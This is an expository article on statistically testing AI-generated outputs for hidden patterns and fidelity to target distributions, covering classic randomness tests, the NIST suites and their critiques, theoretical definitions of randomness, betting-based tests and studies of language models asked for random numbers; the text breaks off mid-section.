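# Testing AI-generated outputs for hidden patterns and for fidelity to the intended distribution

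## What it means to test generated outputs

People often use AI outputs in bulk. A language model may write passwords, choose which option is correct in each of a hundred quiz questions, or simulate a thousand survey respondents who should resemble a real population. An auditor can learn almost nothing about the whole set from one password or one simulated respondent, so they collect many outputs and apply statistical tests to them. Statisticians and cryptographers developed most of these tests before language models existed, for dice, random number generators and economic forecasts.

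An auditor may want to know whether someone could find and use a pattern in the outputs, say to guess the next password, or whether the outputs follow the *target distribution*, the probabilities their designer intended. A *randomness test* looks for patterns by checking whether a sequence could have come from independent draws in which every value is equally likely. A *fidelity test* compares the outputs with the target, which may be a formula or a sample of real data.

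Output can have the right frequencies and still follow a pattern, and it can also have the wrong frequencies without any pattern. Suppose a program prints the digits 0 to 9 in order, 100 times over. Each digit makes up exactly a tenth of the output, which is what a fair ten-sided die would give on average, but anyone who watches for a few seconds can predict the next digit. In contrast, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 produces tosses with no pattern over time, but their frequencies are wrong for a fair coin.

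### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the tester tries to refute. Here the null hypothesis is that the outputs are as intended. The tester chooses a statistic, a number that summarises the data, and works out how it would vary from sample to sample if the null hypothesis were true. If the statistic for the real sample is more extreme than chance would plausibly produce, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this procedure for random bits.

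The *p-value* makes "plausibly" exact: it is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The tester fixes a significance level α in advance and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. At α = 0.01, a common choice in cryptography, about one in 100 good sequences will fail. *Statistical Analysis*, a page by the random number service RANDOM.ORG, adds that it would be suspicious if every block of numbers passed every test, because a truly random source must occasionally produce blocks that look odd.

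The opposite mistake is to pass a bad source. Its probability is β, and a test's *power*, 1 − β, is the probability that it detects a given departure when that departure is present. Outputs can go wrong in infinitely many ways, and Rukhin and colleagues note that each way has its own β. For example, a test can have excellent power to detect a biased coin but none to detect a repeating cycle.

The tester should also choose the statistic before looking at the data. Under fair independent draws, the digits 0 to 9 repeated 100 times have probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but so does every other sequence of 1,000 digits. *Randomness Tests*, a paper on the theory behind such tests, points out that one could therefore make whatever outcome occurred the entire rejection region and reject a true hypothesis. The repeated digits are strong evidence against fair draws because they follow a short rule that someone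 could have written down beforehand, "each digit is one more than the last".

### Marginal and joint distributions

The *marginal distribution* gives the probabilities of a single output, ignoring its relation to the others. The *joint distribution* gives the probabilities of a whole sequence or set, including how the outputs depend on one another. *Independence* means that knowing some outputs does not help to predict another. For two events A and B the condition is

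P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B),

and when all the outputs are independent, multiplying the marginal probabilities gives the joint ones. A random position in the digit sequence holds a 3 with probability 1/10, and the position after it holds a 4 with probability 1/10. Independence would put the pair 34 at one place in 100. It stands at one place in 10.

### Tests of fit

The chi-square test works on counts. The tester sorts the outputs into k categories, counts the number Oᵢ in each, and works out the number Eᵢ that the target predicts:

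χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Large values of χ² are evidence against the target distribution. The p-value comes from the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, the number of counts that can still vary once the total is fixed. In *Modifications of Knuth Randomness Tests for Integer and Binary Sequences*, Koçak, Sulak and colleagues (2017) split 32 bits into 16 two-bit numbers and get counts of 3, 3, 6 and 4, where the target predicts 4 each. This gives χ² = 1.5 and a p-value of 0.68, so the sequence passes easily. They also give the usual rule that every category needs an expected count of at least 5, which their example just misses with expected counts of 4.

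For the repeated digits, every count equals its expected value of 100, so χ² is exactly 0 and the p-value is 1. In the manual by Rukhin and colleagues, a p-value of 1 means that the sequence "appears to have perfect randomness". It can also be read as a warning, because p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis, so a value of almost exactly 1 is as odd as a value of almost exactly 0. The notes to Diehard (an older collection of randomness tests), as reproduced by Stata, treat a p-value of 0 or 1 to six or more decimal places as a gross failure. Random draws of 1,000 digits would produce ten counts of exactly 100 less than once in a trillion tries.

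But this check catches the sequence only because its counts are too even. Suppose the program rolls a fair ten-sided die 1,000 times and prints the results in ascending order. The counts are now as uneven as a fair die should make them, yet an observer who always guesses that the next result will match the last is wrong only about ten times in 1,000. No test that uses only the counts can detect this pattern, because sorting doesn't change them.

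Whether a coin fails a chi-square test depends on the target distribution, so a reported failure is incomplete without the target. Suppose 1,000 tosses give 690 heads. If the target is a fair coin, the expected counts are 500 heads and 500 tails, and χ² = 144.4, far above the 6.6 threshold for failing at the 1% level. If the target is a 0.7 probability of heads, the expected counts are 700 and 300, and the same tosses pass with χ² = 0.48 and a p-value of about 0.49.

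A pass on a small sample may mean little more than that the test had low power. Penn State's statistics lesson *Chi-Square Goodness-of-Fit Tests* gives the example of a student body assumed to be 60% female and a sample of 100 students with 53 women. χ² is 2.04, below the 3.84 needed to reject the 60% claim at the 5% level. With the same proportions in a sample of 1,000, χ² would be 20.4 and the test would reject the claim.

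Continuous outputs, such as waiting times or incomes, have no natural categories. For these the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the target's *cumulative distribution function* F₀(x), the probability of a value of x or less. If Fₙ(x) is the share of the n outputs at or below x, the statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max |Fₙ(x) − F₀(x)|

With 1,000 outputs, a gap (D) above roughly 0.043 fails the test at the 5% level. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, asked six language models for random strings of characters and applied the test to the characters. All six models failed, with D ranging from 0.082 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.197 for Grok-4.20. To compare sampling methods, they prefer D to its p-value, because with enough data even a trivial deviation leads to rejection, and the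 p-value no longer shows which of two methods is closer to the target.

Shuffling a sample changes neither D nor the χ² of its counts, so neither statistic depends on order. Their p-values still assume independent draws, however, and dependence can make the tests reject samples whose marginal distribution is correct. For example, if each of 100 fair coin tosses is recorded ten times, the marginal probabilities are exactly one half, but the chi-square test at the 1% level rejects about 37% of such sequences because the 1,000 entries contain only as much information as 100 tosses.

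### Tests of independence

To catch patterns in order, the tester needs a statistic that depends on order. The serial test extends the chi-square test to pairs of symbols. Koçak and colleagues use a version from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which the tester cuts the sequence into non-overlapping pairs and counts each of the d² possible pairs of d symbols. The test has d² − 1 degrees of freedom. A thousand digits make 500 pairs, so each of the 100 possible pairs has an expected count of 5, which is just enough for the test. In the repeated digits, only 01, 23, 45, 67 and 89 occur, 100 times each. This gives a χ² of 9,500, whereas independent uniform digits would give about 99. Counting overlapping pairs as well adds 12, 34, 56, 78 and 90, so only 10 of the 100 possible adjacent pairs occur.

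A run is an unbroken stretch of equal symbols, and the runs test counts how many there are. NIST's *Runs Test*, a glossary entry, describes the aim as finding out whether the sequence oscillates too fast or too slowly. For numbers, the tester first marks each value + or − according to whether it lies above or below the median and drops the values equal to it. University of Saskatchewan's *Runs Test* does this by hand for 20 numbers with median 27. Nine of each sign remain, in 9 runs; the critical values are 5 and 15, so the test gives no reason to doubt that the order is random. In general, with n₊ plus signs and n₋ minus signs, independence predicts an average of

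1 + 2n₊n₋ / (n₊ + n₋)

runs. For the repeated digits that is 501. The sequence has 200, since five low digits always alternate with five high ones, and the shortfall is about 19 standard deviations. For a coin with 690 heads and 310 tails the prediction is 429, and independent tosses will usually land close to it. The formula uses the actual counts of each sign, so bias alone does not lead to failure.

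Autocorrelation measures how far each output moves with the one h places later:

rₕ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₕ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the average of the sequence. Independent outputs give values near zero at every lag h, and in a sequence of 1,000, about 95% of them fall within ±0.062. The repeated digits give 0.46 at lag 1 and 0.99 at lag 10. Autocorrelation detects only linear relations, so it can miss strong dependence of other kinds.

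### Two measures of uncertainty

A sequence can pass every test of independence and still be easy to guess, as the 0.7 coin is. Sönmez Turan (2021), in *NIST SP 800 90 Series*, a talk on NIST's standards for random bits, gives two measures of how uncertain an output is, both in bits:

Shannon entropy: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Min-entropy: H∞ = −log₂ (max pᵢ)

*Shannon entropy* is the average uncertainty over all possible outputs. *Min-entropy*, written H∞, depends only on the most likely output. An attacker who guesses that output first has a 2^(−H∞) probability of being right on that guess. A fair coin has 1 bit of both Shannon entropy and min-entropy. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 has 0.88 bits of Shannon entropy and 0.51 bits of min-entropy.

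The gap between Shannon entropy and min-entropy can be far wider. Sönmez Turan describes a generator of 128-bit keys that returns the all-zero key half of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the remaining 2¹²⁸ − 1 keys. Its Shannon entropy is 65 bits, but its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an attacker who tries the all-zero key succeeds half of the time. Min-entropy is therefore the measure to use for passwords and keys.

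Both formulas require a distribution, and it is easy to choose the wrong distribution. Taken by itself, a digit of the repeated sequence has log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of entropy under both formulas, the maximum for ten symbols. Once the observer has seen the previous digit, the entropy is zero. NIST's procedure therefore includes predictors, which are programs that guess each output from the earlier ones and count their correct guesses. Even so, Sönmez Turan cautions that no set of general-purpose tests can measure the entropy per output of an arbitrary sequence. It is better to understand how the source works and model it.

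### How the two kinds of test are related

The two kinds of test overlap. Florida State University's *TestU01* slides, which describe a software library of more than 160 randomness tests, give the null hypothesis as a perfect uniform generator and the alternative as a sequence "not perfectly uniform or independent". Under the null hypothesis, each of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 digits is equally likely. A randomness test is therefore a fidelity test whose target is the joint distribution of independent uniform draws. The repeated digits are not independent and the 0.7 coin is not uniform, so both depart from that target.

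Whether a pattern is exploitable also depends on the target distribution. An *exploitable pattern* is a regularity that lets an observer predict better or gain more than the target distribution would allow. Someone who keeps betting on heads at even odds will profit from the 0.7 coin over time, and such bets can test the claim that the coin is fair. At odds set for a 0.7 coin, the same bettor gains nothing on average.

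For other targets there is a conversion, the *probability integral transform*. Take a continuous output Y and replace it with Z = F₀(Y), the target's probability of a value no larger than Y. *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008), a discussion paper of the Reserve Bank of Australia, gives the plain version: an observation at the median becomes 0.5, and one at the 90th percentile becomes 0.9. If Y really follows the target, Z is uniform between 0 and 1. The proof takes one line:

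P(Z ≤ z) = P(Y ≤ F₀⁻¹(z)) = F₀(F₀⁻¹(z)) = z

An auditor can thus transform simulated incomes or waiting times and run the randomness tests on the result. The transform does not apply directly to a coin, which has only two outcomes. A standard fix is to draw a uniform number between 0 and 0.7 for each head and between 0.7 and 1 for each tail. If the probability of heads is 0.7, the resulting numbers are uniform between 0 and 1.

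In some target distributions, each output should depend on earlier ones. A faithful weather simulator, for example, should produce similar temperatures on consecutive days, so its raw temperatures ought to fail a runs test. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, studied this case for economic forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for the next value. They proved that if the tester transforms each output with the distribution the target assigns to it *given the earlier outputs*, a faithful sequence still becomes independent and uniform. This result is stronger than what the one-line proof shows, because it covers the whole joint distribution.

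A rejection after the transform does not show whether uniformity or independence failed. For this reason, Diebold and colleagues thought formal tests had little practical use and recommended plots instead. A histogram of the transformed values is flat if they are uniform. Where it rises above the flat line, the source produces too many outputs in that part of the range. To check for dependence, they plotted autocorrelations of the values and of their squares, cubes and fourth powers. The powers can reveal cases where past outputs affect the spread of the next output but not its average.

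All of this requires a formula for the target distribution, and if each output is meant to depend on earlier ones, it requires a formula at every step. An auditor who has only a reference sample usually uses a *two-sample test*, which compares two sets of outputs directly, for example with kernel methods.

### Four ways in which the questions part

Testing for hidden patterns and testing for fidelity to the intended distribution would give the same answer if an auditor could test the full joint distribution against a uniform target, with unlimited data and computing power and with everything that any observer knows. Real audits fall short of this in four ways.

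In the most common case, the fidelity test covers only the marginal distribution, as with the repeated digits. Testing further is hard because the data required grows quickly with block length. At five expected occurrences per category, a test on pairs of digits needs 1,000 digits, a test on triples needs 15,000, and a test on blocks of ten needs 500 billion. A language model can match the marginal distribution but lose independence without anyone intending it. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4, asked for dice rolls, kept them looking uniform by making them depend on one another. The risk depends on how the auditor requests samples. In *batch generation*, where one response contains many samples, each output can depend on the ones before it. With *independent requests*, where each call returns one sample and shares no context with the others, testing the marginal distribution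 is nearly sufficient, provided that the sampler draws afresh each time.

Output can also depart from its intended distribution without showing any pattern that a tester has the computing power to find. A *pseudorandom generator* is a deterministic algorithm that expands a short secret seed into a long sequence that looks random. From a 128-bit seed it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different sequences, while there are 2 to the power of a million possible million-bit sequences. Nearly every sequence therefore has probability zero, and the joint distribution of the bits is far from uniform. A tester with unlimited time could run every seed and look for a match, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds. For a well-designed generator, cryptographers know of no shortcut that would make the search practical, so neither an auditor nor an attacker can make use of the departure from uniformity.

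Sometimes the target itself is easy to guess. Suppose someone specifies a key generator that returns all zeros half the time, and a program implements the specification exactly. The program will pass every fidelity test against that target, however large the sample, but an attacker will still open half the locks on the first try. The attacker gains nothing beyond what the target allows, so the fault lies in the choice of target. Computing the target's min-entropy exposes this fault.

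Finally, the observer may hold a key or seed that the tester lacks. Rukhin and colleagues point out that anyone who knows a pseudorandom generator's seed and algorithm can predict its output completely. More computing power would in principle help the tester in that case, but it does not always help. If someone rolls a fair ten-sided die 1,000 times, gives a friend a copy of the results, and then publishes them one by one, the friend can predict every digit. Yet the digits are faithful to the uniform target in their full joint distribution, so no test of the digits alone, on any computer, has grounds to reject them.

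## The NIST randomness test suite and what a pass proves

The best-known battery, or ready-made collection, of randomness tests is NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-22, which consists of a manual by Rukhin and colleagues and free software that runs the tests. For mathematical reasons, no battery can prove that a generator is safe to use, though people often cite a pass as proof. NIST no longer accepts that inference for cryptography.

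### Origin in the testing of ciphers

In the late 1990s NIST was choosing the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher for general use. A good cipher's output should look like fair coin tosses to anyone without the key, so NIST made this one of the criteria for the 15 candidates. Soto (1999), in *Randomness Testing of the Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Algorithms*, prepared nine data sets for each candidate, about 29 billion bits in all, and ran between 59 and 187 tests on each set. For one of the sets, Soto encrypted a block of zeros under a random key, flipped one bit of the key, encrypted the block again and recorded which output bits changed. In a good cipher, about half of the output bits change, with no pattern.

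Nine candidates showed no deviation from randomness, including Rijndael, which became the AES. Another candidate, HPC, failed badly. In its worst test, 92 of 384 sequences failed, where Soto expected no more than 9. The reason, which cryptographers at Leuven had already reported, is that one HPC key in 256 has an equivalent, a different key that encrypts everything the same way. Each of Soto's sequences drew on 64 random keys, so about 22% of the sequences should include at least one such key, close to the 24% that failed.

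The other five candidates gave inconclusive results, mostly because a test rejected one or two more sequences than the limit allowed. After further simulations, Soto advised treating the results for two of them, Twofish and RC6, as statistical anomalies.

### The 15 tests

NIST published the suite in October 2000 and last revised it in 2010. Each test takes a string of bits and produces one or more p-values, under the null hypothesis that the bits are independent tosses of a fair coin.

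| Test | What it measures | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of ones in the whole sequence | Overall bias |
| Block frequency | Share of ones in each block | Bias that comes and goes |
| Runs | Number of unbroken stretches of equal bits | Switching too fast or too slowly |
| Longest run | Longest stretch of ones in each block | Clusters of ones |
| Matrix rank | Rank of 32 × 32 tables filled with the bits | Rows that are sums of other rows |
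| Spectral | Peaks in the Fourier transform | Periodic repetition |
| Non-overlapping template | Occurrences of chosen strings, such as 000000001 | Strings that turn up too often or too rarely |
| Overlapping template | Occurrences of a string of ones | Too many or too few long runs |
| Maurer's universal | Distance back to the last copy of each block | Sequences that compress well |
| Linear complexity | Shortest linear rule that reproduces each block | Output from a simple linear rule |
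| Serial | Frequency of every pattern of a given length | Uneven patterns |
| Approximate entropy | Pattern frequencies at two successive lengths | Too much regularity |
| Cumulative sums | Furthest point of a random walk | Surplus ones or zeros early or late |
| Random excursions | Visits to each position between returns to zero | Odd behaviour within cycles of the walk |
| Random excursions variant | Total visits to each position | Positions visited too often or too rarely |

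The random walk in the last three rows goes up one step for each 1 and down one for each 0.

The linear complexity test, which matters most for what follows, measures the length of the shortest linear feedback shift register that can reproduce a block of bits. Such a register makes each new bit by adding certain earlier bits and outputting 1 if the sum is odd or 0 if it is even. In the 13-bit block 1101011110001, an example from Rukhin and colleagues, adding the first two of any four neighbouring bits in this way gives the bit that follows them. A four-bit register can therefore reproduce the entire block. A random block of that length needs a register of 6.8 bits on average, and a long random block needs one about half as long as the block.

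The tests need very different amounts of data. The frequency and runs tests need at least 100 bits, the spectral test 1,000, the matrix rank test 38,912, and the linear complexity test a million.

### The pass rule and false alarms

A sequence passes a test if its p-value is at least 0.01. A perfect source thus fails each test about one time in 100, and over a whole battery the false alarms accumulate. If the 15 tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be

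1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 0.14.

In practice, the chance of at least one false alarm is higher because several tests produce many p-values. The non-overlapping template test alone can produce 148, one for each string. Rukhin and colleagues count 161 tests in all and found very little overlap among them, so independence is a fair approximation. If the tests were independent, they would raise at least one false alarm 80% of the time. An auditor who runs every test on one sequence and rejects the source at the first failure will therefore reject most good sources.

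One remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. With 15 tests at a level of about 0.0007 each, the probability of any false alarm stays at or below 1%, however the tests depend on one another. The stricter level also reduces the power of every test.

Rukhin and colleagues instead collect many sequences and judge each test by the share of sequences that pass it. For m sequences, this share should lie within

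0.99 ± 3√(0.99 × 0.01 / m).

With 1,000 sequences, the lower limit on the proportion that pass is 0.9806, so a test may reject up to 19 of them. The p-values should also spread evenly between 0 and 1. To check this, the tester sorts the p-values from at least 55 sequences into ten bins and applies a chi-square test. This second check can catch a source whose sequences all match expectations too closely, as the repeated digits 0 to 9 do. If a source fails either check, Rukhin and colleagues advise testing new samples before drawing a conclusion. The full procedure can require a billion bits, which a hardware generator can easily produce but which are expensive to get from a language model.

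### Saarinen's case for withdrawal

In *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* (2022), Saarinen urged NIST to withdraw the manual as harmful to security. (GM/T 0005-2012 is a Chinese standard with very similar tests.) Saarinen objected that very weak generators pass, and that vendors and researchers then present the pass as evidence of security. One of Saarinen's examples is a 2020 proposal to draw random numbers from DNA synthesis, which reported SP 800-22 results but did not assess entropy.

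Most of the evidence comes from the manual's appendix, which describes nine pseudorandom generators. Saarinen considers none of them suitable for modern cryptography. One multiplies its last value by 950,706,376 and keeps the remainder after division by 2³¹ − 1. It has only about two billion possible states, so a laptop can try them all. Another squares its last value, keeps the remainder after division by a fixed 512-bit number, and outputs the whole result, so anyone who sees one block can compute the next.

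Saarinen writes in the abstract that all nine generators pass, but in the conclusion only that "many" do. The weaker claim is correct, because one of the nine is bound to fail the linear complexity test. That generator makes each bit from the previous bit and the bit 127 places back, so a linear feedback shift register of 127 bits can always reproduce its output. The test uses blocks of at least 500 bits, and reproducing a random block of 500 bits would take a register of about 250.

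The suite can miss a longer linear rule, however. The Mersenne Twister, the default generator in many programming languages, follows such a rule, and *Random number generator testing*, a consultancy's guide, reports that it passes the suite easily. Its internal state has 19,937 bits, while the suite's blocks have at most 5,000. An observer who has seen 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can solve for the internal state and predict all later outputs.

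Saarinen also points out that good physical noise sources would fail the suite, even though nobody can predict them, because they are rarely uniform.

### The case for keeping the tests

Rukhin and colleagues offer the tests as a possible first step. They write that no set of tests can certify a generator or replace cryptanalysis, the search for ways to break it, so a pass does not prove security. *Random number generator testing* argues that the suite is undemanding but that any secure generator ought to pass it. A clear failure is therefore informative, as with HPC, even though a pass is not.

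Saarinen replies that when a programmer has implemented a published algorithm, comparing its output with published correct answers reveals more about such faults than any statistical test could. This seems right for standard ciphers, but an auditor who has only a model's outputs has no correct answers to compare them with. For that auditor, a failed test is real evidence, and the digits that language models produce on request can fail the suite.

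NIST has decided to keep the suite and restrict its purpose. In its January 2022 *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-22 Revision 1a*, it proposed to clarify how people should use the tests. In April, after more comments, NIST (2022) strengthened the wording to say that the revision would clarify the suite's purpose, "in particular rejecting its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators". In May 2026, NIST's web page for the manual by Rukhin and colleagues still offered the 2010 text, with a note that a revision was to come.

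Both the documentation and the software of the NIST suite contain mistakes. *Testing the Tests* (Riesinger and Fuß, 2025) lists imprecise constants, wrong worked examples and bugs in the reference code. For instance, Rukhin and colleagues give the p-value for their ten-bit example of the serial test as 0.9057 in one paragraph and as 0.8088, the correct figure, a few lines later. In 2009 NIST told users to disregard the spectral test until it had fixed a fault, and in 2014 it corrected both template tests. A lone failure may therefore come from an error in the test.

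### SP 800-90B and stronger batteries

To validate the noise sources in cryptographic products, NIST uses another standard, SP 800-90B. Its tests estimate min-entropy, so a source need not be uniform to qualify. The tester takes at least a million raw samples, before any processing has smoothed them, applies several estimators and keeps the lowest result. The simplest estimator uses the share p̂ of the most common value among L samples and adds a margin for sampling error:

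H = −log₂ (p̂ + 2.576 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / (L − 1)))

A coin that lands heads 700,000 times in a million tosses fails the frequency test of SP 800-22. The most common value estimate in SP 800-90B still gives it 0.51 bits of entropy per toss. If the other estimators in SP 800-90B do not give a lower figure, a designer can make a 128-bit key by collecting 250 or more tosses and condensing them with a hash function.

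These estimators can't recognise a pseudorandom generator. If the generator's seed is public, its output has no entropy, yet the estimates will be close to the maximum. The tester therefore needs access to the raw noise and, ideally, a *stochastic model*, which describes the physical process mathematically and uses that description to derive the possible distributions of the outputs. The tests then check whether the source behaves as the model predicts. Saarinen notes that SP 800-90B permits but doesn't require such a model, while the German evaluation method AIS 20/31 commonly requires one. NIST plans to emphasise models more in later revisions of the SP 800-90 series.

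*NIST Special Publication 800-90B Comments* reports that the SP 800-90B check on data collected after restarts fails some correctly working sources much more often than intended, though most of the other tests behave as expected.

Stronger batteries take the same approach as SP 800-22 but run more tests on more data. BigCrush, the largest standard battery in the TestU01 library, applies 106 tests to about 2³⁸ numbers. The Mersenne Twister fails BigCrush's linear complexity tests, which examine much longer blocks than NIST's do. PractRand, another test package, keeps doubling the amount of data, which lets it detect smaller departures from randomness.

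### Why no finite battery suffices

A short program can produce a predictable sequence that passes any battery, however strong. Suppose that there are 15 tests and that each rejects 1% of all million-bit sequences. Together they reject at most 15%, so at least 85% of sequences pass all of them. A program can run a well-designed public generator from seed 1, then seed 2 and so on, until an output passes all 15 tests, and then print that output. It should need only one or two tries. Anyone who has the program can predict every bit of the printed sequence. If the tester adds a 16th test that rejects this sequence, the program can move on to the next seed.

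The digits of well-known constants can also pass. In a worked example from Rukhin and colleagues, the first million binary digits of e pass the linear complexity test with a p-value of 0.85, even though anyone can compute them.

In 1966 the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a definition of randomness for infinite sequences of bits that uses all possible tests at once. A test is a program that lists, for each level m = 1, 2, 3, …, a set Uₘ of sequences to reject, where fair coin tosses land in Uₘ with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. A sequence fails the test if it lies in Uₘ for every m, which means it is rejected at every significance level. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if it passes every such test. The binary digits of e, for example, are not random by this definition. Let Uₘ contain all sequences that begin with the first m binary digits of e. A program can compute these digits, and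 coin tosses land in Uₘ with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so this is a valid test, and e fails it because e lies in every Uₘ.

Almost all sequences qualify. Each test fails a set of sequences with probability zero, and since one can number all programs 1, 2, 3, …, the failures of all the tests together still have probability zero. Martin-Löf also showed that a single *universal test* can do the work of all of them. At level m it rejects whatever test number k rejects at level m + k, for every k. The probabilities add up to at most

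2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺²⁾ + … = 2⁻ᵐ,

so the combination is a valid test, and a sequence that fails any of the component tests fails this one too.

No program can determine which sequences pass the universal test. A program can run the test and confirm a rejection when one appears, but until then it cannot rule out a later rejection. To see that no cleverer method exists, suppose a program could decide, for any finite string, whether some infinite continuation of it stays outside U₁. A program could then build a sequence bit by bit, always choosing a bit that leaves such a continuation open. This sequence would stay outside U₁ and so pass the universal test. But every sequence that a program can produce fails the test, for the same reason as e does, so the supposed program cannot exist.

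### Yao's theorem

Martin-Löf's definition is too strict for practical use, since every pseudorandom generator fails it. Cryptographers consider only tests that an observer with limited computing power could run. They count a test as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the seed's length. A generator is secure if, for every efficient test, the difference between the probability that its output passes and the probability that coin tosses pass becomes negligible as the seed gets longer.

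This still covers an endless variety of tests. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved that it is enough to consider one type, the *next-bit predictor*, which reads the first i bits of an output and predicts the next. If no efficient predictor is right noticeably more than half the time at any position, the generator passes every efficient test.

The converse is easier to prove. Given a good predictor, a tester uses it to guess a bit of the sequence and accepts the sequence if the guess is right. Coin tosses pass this test exactly half the time, and the generator's output passes more often.

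For the harder half, suppose some test accepts the generator's n-bit outputs more often than coin tosses, by a margin of ε. Let the i-th mixed sequence take its first i bits from the generator and the rest from a coin. As i goes from 0 to n, the acceptance rate rises by ε, so at some step it rises by at least ε/n. That step changes the source of only one bit, which is the bit to predict. The predictor takes the generator's first i bits, adds a random guess for the next one, fills the rest with coin tosses and runs the test. If the test accepts, the predictor keeps its guess, and otherwise it switches to the opposite bit. The prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + ε/n.

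Dividing by n can make the edge tiny. A test with a margin of 0.1 on million-bit outputs guarantees a predictor with an edge of only one in ten million. An auditor also can't verify the theorem's condition by running tests, because it covers all efficient predictors, including those nobody has thought of. Nobody has proved that a secure generator exists, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem. Cryptographers trust particular generators because years of attempts to break them have failed.

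All this assumes that the observer does not know the seed. As Saarinen observes, standard cryptographic algorithms pass the NIST suite even with no secret seed. For example, encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3, … with AES under a key of 128 zeros produces output that passes every test in the suite, though anyone who knows the method can compute all of it. In other cases, only one party may be able to compute the output. Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that NIST recommended until 2014, had constants that could contain a backdoor. Whoever chose them could have kept a secret number and used it to work out the generator's internal state from its output, and no one else could have detected this from the output.

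### Testing by betting

Another way to test a claim about probabilities is to bet against it. The French mathematician Jean Ville developed the idea in 1939, and Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk have since built a general theory of probability and testing on it. A bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each output before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if the target distribution were correct. The bettor may use any strategy but may never go into debt.

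Suppose that the target gives outcome x the probability p(x) and the bettor thinks that q(x) is right. The bettor can spread the whole capital over the outcomes in proportion to q. When x occurs, the capital is multiplied by q(x)/p(x). If the target is correct, the average multiplier is

Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1,

so the bettor gains nothing on average. Ville proved that under a correct target the probability of *ever* reaching a capital of c is at most 1/c. A bettor who turns 1 into 20 has therefore found evidence against the target at the 5% level.

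The 5% guarantee applies throughout the test, so a bettor can check the capital after every output and stop at any time. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because an auditor who recomputes a p-value after every output and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05 will eventually reject any source, even a perfect one.

If the outputs really follow q, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ (q(x)/p(x))

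bits per output. This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of q from p, and no other strategy grows faster in the long run. Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, and let the bettor bet at even odds. Each head multiplies the capital by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each tail by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The growth rate is

0.6 × log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.8 = 0.029 bits per toss.

Growing twentyfold takes log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, or about 149 tosses. For a coin with probability 0.55, the rate falls to 0.0072 bits per toss and the number of tosses rises to about 600, because halving a small bias roughly quadruples the number needed.

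These are averages, and individual runs vary a lot. After 149 tosses of the 0.6 coin, about one bettor in six still has less than twice the starting capital. The freedom to stop at any time also reduces power somewhat. A conventional one-sided test with the number of tosses fixed at 149 in advance would detect the bias about three times in four, while the bettor will have reached 20 by then in somewhat more than half of all runs.

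The bettor also has to estimate the coin's bias fairly accurately. Someone who bets as if the 0.6 coin had a probability of 0.7 multiplies the capital by 1.4 after a win and by 0.6 after a loss. The average growth is −0.0035 bits per toss, so this bettor slowly goes broke despite backing the right side. A bettor's failure to profit therefore shows only that one strategy does not work.

The same method can test fidelity to a biased target, because p can be any distribution, and it can detect patterns over time, because q can depend on earlier outputs. Suppose the output repeats the digits 0 to 9 in order, and the odds are fair for a ten-sided die. A bettor who stakes everything on the next digit in the cycle multiplies their capital by ten with each bet, passing 20 after two bets. Bets on the overall frequency of each digit would earn nothing over a full cycle.

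The growth rate measures how exploitable a pattern is, which depends on what the bettor knows. Someone who knows the seed of a pseudorandom generator can double their capital on every bit at even odds, passing 20 times the starting amount after five bits. If the generator is secure, a bettor without the seed who uses any efficient strategy has at most about a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount.

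## Language models asked for random numbers

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then draws one using a pseudorandom generator. A number that a model returns on request therefore comes from a random draw, but the draw follows the model's own probabilities, which may not match the requested distribution.

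### Eleven models and 15 distributions

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, for samples from 15 target distributions. These included a uniform draw between 0 and 1, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, the bell curve, and heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are fairly common. For each model and target, they collected 1,000 samples by batch generation, where a single prompt asked for 1,000 independent samples, and another 1,000 by independent requests, where each prompt asked for exactly one number.

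They used the chi-square test for the three discrete targets. For the other 12, they drew 1,000 reference numbers from a standard software library and applied the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative curves. At their 1% significance level, a sample fails if the gap exceeds about 0.073. A perfect sampler would pass all 15 tests about 86% of the time.

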